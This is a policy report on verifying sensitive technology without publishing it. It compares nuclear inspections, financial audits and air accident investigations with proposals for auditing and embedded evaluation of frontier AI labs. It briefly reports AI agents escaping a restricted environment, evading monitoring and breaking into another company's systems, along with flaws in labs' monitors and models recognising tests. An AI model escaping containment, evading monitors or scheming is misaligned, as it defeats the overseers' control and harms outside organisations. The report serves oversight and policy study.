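# Verifying sensitive technology without publishing it: nuclear inspections, financial audits, aviation investigations and frontier AI

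## What it means to verify something without publishing it

Verification means that someone other than the party concerned checks a claim or a commitment. In several fields, verifiers must examine things that nobody can safely or lawfully publish. Nuclear inspectors visit uranium enrichment plants, financial auditors read a company's contracts and ledgers, and air accident investigators listen to cockpit recordings. They do this in private, then give the public a conclusion. Researchers, governments and AI companies now disagree about whether a similar arrangement can work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

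On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published its findings on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR in and supplied internal data over about 11 weeks. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a notice that METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted (removed as sensitive) a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing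 what they covered.

How far should a reader believe a conclusion when only the checker has seen the evidence? What must be true of the checker, their access and the rules on publication for that belief to be reasonable?

In this report, the inspected party is the state, company or operator that holds the secrets and whose claims are being examined. The checker is whoever verifies those claims: an inspector in the nuclear field, an auditor in finance, an investigator in aviation or an evaluator in AI. The public conclusion is the part of the checker's findings that everyone may read.

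Verification in the strict sense needs a definite claim to test, and some fields start with a clearer claim than others. Nuclear inspectors test a state's declaration of how much nuclear material it holds, and auditors test a company's stated profits. Air accident investigators start with wreckage and try to find out what happened, testing the airline's and manufacturer's accounts along the way. In November, METR did some open-ended investigation and some testing of claims. It estimated a rate of progress, which was an open question, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it tested what Anthropic had already said about its own models.

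### Four things to settle

Any regime for verifying something without publishing it has to settle what the checker may see, what the checker may say, who checks the checker, and what happens after a bad finding. A good answer on one point does not guarantee a good answer on the others. For example, a checker may have full access to a site but have to keep nearly everything confidential, or be free to publish but have seen very little.

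Access depends heavily on who can refuse a request. The commentator Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR received more than it expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so its conclusion relies on Anthropic having measured well and reported honestly. Anthropic has since widened access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. Outsiders with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators.

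The rules on what METR may say have changed from one engagement to the next. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR had read the unredacted report, and it reviewed both the company's argument and the redactions in the public version. For a September summary of tests on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft and Anthropic could review and edit it. METR signed off on the final wording, which came from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The November terms are clearly better for readers than the September ones, because readers can see where a declared redaction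 removed material but cannot see what was edited.

Someone also has to check the evaluators, starting with their funding. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani note that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and that METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. So a company can have some influence over an evaluator it does not pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the authority to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rely more on readers. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk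 should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators have to set out their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

An honest checker can also leak secrets, because holding confidential information from several rival companies makes it a target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March they stole a key that gave paid access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May they probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and it counted both incidents as near-misses. It protects secrets partly by limiting what its own staff know. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality,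 and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR can publish such a judgement but has no power to make anyone act on it. In the older fields, a bad finding has greater consequences. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, and an auditor can refuse to give a company's accounts a clean opinion, which lenders and stock exchanges take seriously. Air accident investigators can only make recommendations, but they do so publicly and regulators have to respond. For AI, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues,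 2024) advises companies to commit before an audit to what they will do for each range of results. This is sensible, because a company that decides after the audit will already have a product waiting for release.

### What is sensitive in frontier AI

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can run the model without the company's monitoring and train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the company has no way to recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. For those who don't, a detailed account of how they guard the weights is also sensitive, because a thief could use it to plan a theft.

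Keeping a model's weights secret deprives the public of less than one might expect, because hardly anyone can learn how a model will behave by looking at them. Running the model is more useful, and an evaluator can do that while the weights stay on the company's machines. For the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through its programming interface, with the model's reasoning visible.

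Cyber evaluations, which test how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, are a harder case because their records contain information useful to attackers. The tasks suggest which targets a model can handle. The methods are the instructions and supporting software that got the best performance from the model, and an attacker could use them with another model. Some tests also find real weaknesses in software that people are using, which remain dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

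Another reason to keep cyber evaluations private is that developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test and its solutions can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then pass by recall, and its score will overstate its skill. An evaluator who publishes a test in full may therefore soon need a new one. The overall score seldom reveals much sensitive information, so here the public conclusion can be fairly precise while the evidence stays private. But a score means little to a reader who cannot judge how hard the tasks were or how seriously the evaluator tried.

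The remaining kind of information is training methods and figures for compute, the processing power used to build and run a model. A rival who learns which training technique worked can skip the experiments that failed, and one who learns how much compute went into each stage can infer much about the developer's costs and plans. But some safety questions are very hard to answer without this information. For example, outsiders cannot judge whether AI is speeding up AI research unless they know how much of the improvement came from extra compute.

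### Danger and commercial secrecy

Companies withhold information for two reasons, both of which Anthropic gives. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. The two reasons do not justify withholding the same amount.

Where publication would endanger people, there is a case for withholding the material from everyone who doesn't need it, including most of the checker's own staff, for as long as the danger lasts. That may be weeks for a software weakness and could be years for stolen weights. Commercial secrecy is a reason to keep material from rivals, and from the public only because rivals can read whatever the public can. It is not a good reason to refuse a regulator or a checker who has signed a confidentiality agreement. It also weakens with time, because a training method from two years ago is worth less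 than this month's. Neither reason justifies hiding the fact that a safety claim turned out to be false, except perhaps for a short time while revealing it would point attackers to a weakness they could still exploit.

In practice, commercial and safety reasons for withholding information can overlap. According to METR, Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company could have been protecting its lead while it prepared to sell shares to the public, but the description also fits a safety argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and if faster development is dangerous, keeping technical details from competitors protects everyone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, seems to have had both reasons in mind. Brinsa, citing the Associated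 Press, reports that McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, called the details commercially sensitive and added that they could show other laboratories how to go faster. An outsider cannot tell how much weight each reason carried. The agreement did not require Anthropic to separate them, since it allowed the company to redact anything non-public, whether or not it was dangerous.

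### How three older regimes divide what they know

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspections and measurements, known as nuclear safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and on agreements between the agency and each state. National law governs financial audits, in the United States mainly through the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Air accident investigations follow Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. States implement the annex through their own laws.

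| | Legal basis | What the checker sees | What the public gets | What stays private, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Treaty and agreement with each state | Material accounts, plants, samples | Yearly statement of conclusions | Plant details, from the public and most other states |
| Financial audit | Securities and company law | Ledgers, contracts, bank confirmations | Signed opinion on published accounts | Working papers, from investors and rivals |
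| Air accident investigation | Chicago Convention and national law | Wreckage, flight recorders, witnesses | Full report with causes and advice | Voice recordings, from the public and often the courts |

The amount that reaches the public varies widely. An audit opinion on a large company may run to a few pages of mostly standard wording, while an accident report can describe a flight second by second and omit little except the voice recordings. But the law backs the checker's access in nuclear inspections, financial audits and aviation investigations, whereas METR was at Anthropic by invitation. Brundage and colleagues describe this as normal in AI. They say developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

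### Four proposals for AI

Confidential inspection is the proposal closest to financial audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors deep, secure access to companies. The auditors would publish summaries or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full text. Cotra would have evaluators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, arguing that the science is too young for anyone to take a verdict on trust. The two camps overlap, since several of Cotra's colleagues at METR helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests where the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. In its strongest form, this means classified testing with results that only officials read. Supporters of technical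 proof hope to reduce the need to trust any checker, public or private. They look to devices that measure a secret and display only a yes or a no, and to zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about checking that the older regimes have had decades to discover. One is whether an inspector with limited access can catch a party that hides an activity altogether, which is harder than catching one that misreports it. Another is whether a device can confirm a secret without revealing it, and whether both sides will trust the device. Confidential inspection also depends on what keeps a checker honest when nobody else sees the evidence, a problem that financial auditors have long faced and have not always solved. The case for publication relies heavily on the idea that an industry cannot learn from failures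 it cannot read about, which air accident investigators have had to reconcile with keeping some of their records closed. More basically, Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

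## The case for confidential inspection with published conclusions

Outsiders usually test an AI model shortly before its developer releases it. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing misses much of the danger. A company may use a model internally long before release, and some of the most serious failures could happen then. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model it runs and how staff respond to a warning. Models can recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during a test less reassuring.

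An incident in July 2026 supports the argument. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their restricted environment, evaded its monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than any test of a finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), describes another example from Anthropic, where METR found that changing one setting made the company's monitoring system misclassify the activity of its own AI agents.

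Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors believe that AI companies could show sensitive information to outside safety inspectors. Companies already show such information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Brundage and his co-authors do not think publishing more would be enough, partly because most readers would need an expert to interpret the details. Experience in other industries also gives reason to distrust companies that check their own work.

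### Four levels of assurance

Readers learn little from an announcement that outsiders have examined a company unless they know how thorough the examination was. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which auditors would state in their reports. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. They call it an abstraction error to test one model and infer that the company is safe.

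Limited assurance (AAL-1) takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system through a programming interface, switch its safety filters on and off, and read a small amount of internal material about it. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They take the company's word for most of the rest. They would miss abilities that only skilled testers can reveal, staff who ignore the written policy, and anything the company chose to hide. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

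For moderate assurance (AAL-2), auditors spend months at the company and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see part of the model's inner workings, samples of the training logs, records of how the company used its compute, and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they are testing is the one customers are getting. This should expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and rules that nobody follows. But the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they cannot rule out a secret training run, an undisclosed system or a sophisticated fraud.

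At high assurance (AAL-3), auditors take much less on trust. A lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Continuous monitoring covers the company's compute, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained use of processing power. Auditors should catch most concealment, provided the monitoring works as intended and at least one of them is honest and competent. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

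Very high assurance (AAL-4) borrows from arms control and should hold up even against a well-funded party that takes every chance to cheat. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, check tamper-evident logs and destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers earn rewards for reporting undeclared compute. Auditors should then detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could still miss an evasion technique nobody had thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a US-China agreement on AI safety might need such checks.

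Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading AI company, so the main obstacle is technical. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought the methods for AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

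The audits now available to companies therefore offer good protection against carelessness but little against deceit. They are still worth having. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed weak controls, and Charnock and colleagues describe incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which badly configured tests let models reach the internet and enter other organisations' systems. An auditor with months of access could plausibly have found such faults beforehand. But no auditor working at AAL-2 could promise to find a training run that a company was determined to hide.

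### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues explain in more detail how evaluators could get this kind of access. Under their proposal, embedded evaluators would normally work in the company's offices. The company and the evaluators would have to settle seven questions before starting.

| Question | Options | Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
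| How do they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the company chooses; periodically; after particular events; unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
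| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | No set procedure; a senior employee; an oversight body such as the board; a government body | A named senior employee, then the oversight body, and in time a government body |

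Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Charnock and colleagues start with the company's own use of AI because developers give their most capable models important internal work, and outsiders can learn very little about that work without being there. They prefer a continuous presence because models and internal systems change too quickly for outsiders to keep up through occasional visits. The arrangements they could learn from were much smaller. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

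Under the proposal, a company that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluators a specific reason. It could redact sensitive material from the report, but not findings it merely disliked. The evaluators would say whether any redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish the recommendations it accepted, with a plan for carrying them out.

The procedure for serious concerns is weaker. For now, a warning would go to a senior employee and then to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, both part of their company's own governance. Charnock and colleagues would bring in a government body later, for particularly serious concerns that other mechanisms had failed to resolve. They also mention that a contract could let the company withdraw before the evaluators publish, as a way to manage its legal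 and reputational risk. This would be a bad clause to agree to, because a company could abandon any review that was going badly and the public might never learn why.

### Testing definite claims

Embedded evaluators also need specific claims to check, so Cotra's complaint about vague claims applies to them too. Apollo tries to address it in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The paper focuses on scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

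Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely: training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers; strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it; no model attempted subversion while the company used it internally; and if a model did reason about subversion, the company would detect it.

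These claims are much easier to test than a general assurance that a model is safe, but some can be confirmed more fully than others. One clear example in the logs would disprove the claim about internal use. To confirm it, evaluators would need complete logs and a reliable way to search them, and finding nothing is weak evidence if a model can hide its reasoning. The claim about detection therefore supports the others, and evaluators should probably start with it. They also need to know that the company has shown them every model it runs, which they would have to take on trust at AAL-2.

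Apollo is now trying the design at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside the company for four months and examine all four areas. They plan to publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and to list in each the questions they could not assess.

### From an essay to an accord

Chief executives took up the idea in September 2026. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown to give safety work time to keep up. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. The evaluators would check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow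 down, and noted that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The argument is good because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give evaluators similar access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI also published principles for third-party assessments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement in which, as Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it, and OpenAI made commitments under it. A company that ignored the accord would break a public promise but not a law. The pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, is looser than what Amodei and Altman had promised, because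 a company can work with an outside auditor without giving anyone employee-level access.

The difference began to matter on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each assessor some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the project. In its first assessment, for example, METR will choose its own priorities and experiments but will examine only one large training run. METR could produce valuable findings about that run, but it could not say much about the rest of the company.

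Amodei's later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further and proposes legislation with embedded evaluators as one of its five main elements. Charnock and colleagues give a good reason for wanting a law. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid the risk of embarrassment and legal trouble by keeping evaluators out.

### Dependence on the company

Evaluators who rely on a company for money or future work have a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic faces this problem with the first embedded evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reported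 in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly because pooled and government funding do not exist yet, although it says either would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture does not appear to meet it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, set out in October, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they are evaluating and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is more likely to meet these, because it is a very large firm with many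 other clients. But a financially secure firm can still be reluctant to embarrass a business partner. Accenture helps other organisations adopt AI, and a damning report on Claude would be awkward for any client that had adopted Claude with its help.

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, raises similar doubts. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

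Supporters of confidential inspection accept that inspectors' independence needs protection. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. Anthropic has done part of this by working with Accenture, SecureBio and METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations. If METR and Accenture reached different conclusions about the same model, readers would have good reason to give METR's more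 weight.

These measures address evaluators' dependence on companies for money better than their dependence for access. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation, and an organisation that hopes for another invitation has a reason to avoid conflict with the company even if it charges nothing. A legal right of entry would largely remove that reason. Illinois has gone part of the way with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law but lets them choose the auditor.

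### New routes for theft

Each additional person with deep access to an AI company is someone a spy could bribe or hack. Charnock and colleagues, citing Hurel and colleagues, warn that attackers who took over an evaluator's access might be able to copy model weights, remove safety controls or plant hidden weaknesses. The key that thieves stole from METR in March gave access only to public models. A similar theft could do far more harm if the key gave access to the inner workings of an unreleased model.

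Charnock and colleagues think this is a reason to bring evaluators into the building. Evaluators who work on the company's computers in a locked room do not need to send credentials over the internet, and the company can log what they do and check what they take away. In patent lawsuits, experts for one side read the other side's source code on secured computers at a law firm's offices, where nobody may remove copies and someone records every inspection. If companies that are suing each other can share secrets this way, an AI company and an evaluator it has invited should be able to do so too.

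A locked room is less effective at keeping in what evaluators remember. Evaluators on site will overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach problems, which may be more useful to a rival than any document. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they join a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival. This is fair for individuals, and Apollo's six people add very little to the number at OpenAI who could already leak something. The larger risk is an attack on an organisation such as METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

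Courts can also order the disclosure of confidential material. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators agree to warn the company of any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

A company can use strict controls on what leaves the building to hold back evidence against it. The precautions Charnock and colleagues list include having lawyers review evaluators' notes. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain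 how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but could not judge how serious it was.

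## The case for publishing the evidence

An honest evaluator with full access and no financial ties to the company can still draw the wrong conclusion. Ajeya Cotra thinks this is a particular danger in AI because experts do not yet agree on how to interpret the evidence. In September, when companies had just begun promising to admit evaluators to verify their commitments, Cotra wrote that talk of verifying and auditing was premature.

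### Why other experts need to see it

Cotra's argument is about loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them. It starts from the lack of a settled method for finding out whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a model may score well because its training taught it to game them. Even a correct finding may soon be out of date, since AI that speeds up AI research could make models much more capable within months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes a similar problem with tests of what models can do. Without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, so the results are hard to compare.

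The companies' claims are no better. An auditor can check a company's stated profit against accounting rules, but AI companies make no standard claims about loss of control. According to Cotra, no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an evaluator could confirm them all and still miss something serious. Apollo's four claims about scheming are more precise than most, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as a strong test.

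If nobody can measure the risk reliably and the claims are too vague to test, an evaluator's verdict is a judgement that other experts could reasonably disagree with. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, by proposing explanations, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would then no longer have to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions, though they would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying.

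METR's November estimate shows how much can depend on judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean that growth had hardly sped up, to 2.9. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts could have helped most with this redacted evidence, but they were not allowed to see it.

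Cotra gives two reasons why private discussion among experts would not be enough. First, companies need to know their competitors' safety methods in enough detail to try them, but the law and social pressure make it hard to share such details privately. Companies mostly learn about each other's work from public papers, which tend to leave out the practical details. Second, a private exchange would exclude scientists who work for no AI company. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than company staff from faster AI development, so Cotra expects that standards written with their help would put more weight on safety.

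Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* adds a reason to publish evidence before conclusions. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Redwood proposes that companies publish a risk report instead of a safety case, with the strongest evidence on each side, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of staff. Redwood also raises a good objection, which is that a company can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid collecting it, and a report that finds no compelling evidence of danger can be read as permission to continue. A safety case at least puts the burden of proof on the developer. Redwood agrees that the burden belongs there, but expects developers to write bad safety cases and carry on regardless. As a compromise, it suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where critics can attack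 it.

### Public accountability

People outside the company would bear much of the harm from a wrong judgement, which gives them a claim to see the evidence even if they are not experts. A literally accurate statement can also mislead them. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Confidential access exposed the discrepancy, so the episode also supports inspection, but the public learned of it only because METR could publish its criticism.

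Legislators have begun asking for the evidence too. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have good commercial reasons not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show it to a committee in confidence. He is right to a point, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, but Anthropic could still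 worry about leaks.

When only the verdict is published, readers may also be unable to tell that the evaluator asked the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Job applicants who could read what an auditor had tested, and how, would be more likely to notice what the auditor had left out.

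In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects more broadly to letting AI companies design their own oversight. He accepts that Dario Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow down, and that its proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Bank supervisors are effective because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without that backing, sitting beside much better-paid engineers, will end up applying for the engineers' jobs. His argument is mainly for government power, and it would support compulsory confidential inspection as well as it supports publication. Publication would help outsiders spot an evaluator who had become too friendly with a company, but it could not force the company to act.

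Keeping results secret can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about a White House plan to test models without publishing the results. It asked whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

### What to publish and what to withhold

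Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property and will not have time to document everything. Redwood would let companies remove important intellectual property that has little to do with risk, and perhaps information that is very dangerous in itself. So the two sides disagree mostly about how much to withhold, which should depend on the kind of evidence.

Accounts of past incidents are among the best things to publish. When METR (2026) and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so they returned to clarify them and run more experiments. In their second, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. According to METR's redaction statement, which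 appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so.

Cotra, one of the investigators, believes that a careful reader of the published report can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can. The report left out their prompts and code, but it described their methods in enough detail for readers to criticise them. Some objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts with AI models, including one responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If the investigators had published only a verdict, they would not have had to answer that objection.

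Much of the evidence about alignment is also suitable for publication, such as records of a model misbehaving in tests and descriptions of the training that may have caused it. Experts can easily misread this material, and most of it is of little use to attackers. Unfixed weaknesses in a company's monitoring are an exception. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, that each found new vulnerabilities in the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Publishing a full account before the company fixes them could help an attacker, or a later model trained on that account. After the fixes, the same account could help other companies look for similar weaknesses.

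The case for publication is harder to apply to rates of progress. The public has a great interest in knowing how fast AI is improving and why, and the range of METR's estimates shows how useful a second opinion would be. But much of the best evidence concerns compute and training methods, which companies most want to keep from competitors. Companies could publish some of this evidence in a less revealing form, such as how much their compute had grown since a given date, without disclosing the total.

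The case for publishing is weakest for working exploits, test tasks and model weights. An exploit is a program or set of instructions that takes advantage of a weakness in software. Attackers can use a published exploit immediately, and the software's maker can confirm that it works without publication. Publishing test tasks lets readers judge their difficulty but may make them unreliable for testing the next model. Publishing the weights would let outside scientists run almost any experiment, but no one could undo the release if the model turned out to be dangerous.

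### Rivals and attackers

Anthropic made its November redactions mainly because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious problem for Cotra's argument. It relies on competitors learning from the evidence, and they would learn about capabilities as well as safety. A company can often describe how it monitors its models without revealing how it trained them, but it would struggle to explain why its research had accelerated without showing rivals how to do the same.

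A rule requiring every company to publish would help, because no company would have to give up its secrets alone. Companies would also have less reason to race for a new technique if everyone could soon copy it. But companies outside the rule, including foreign ones, could read the publications without having to publish anything themselves.

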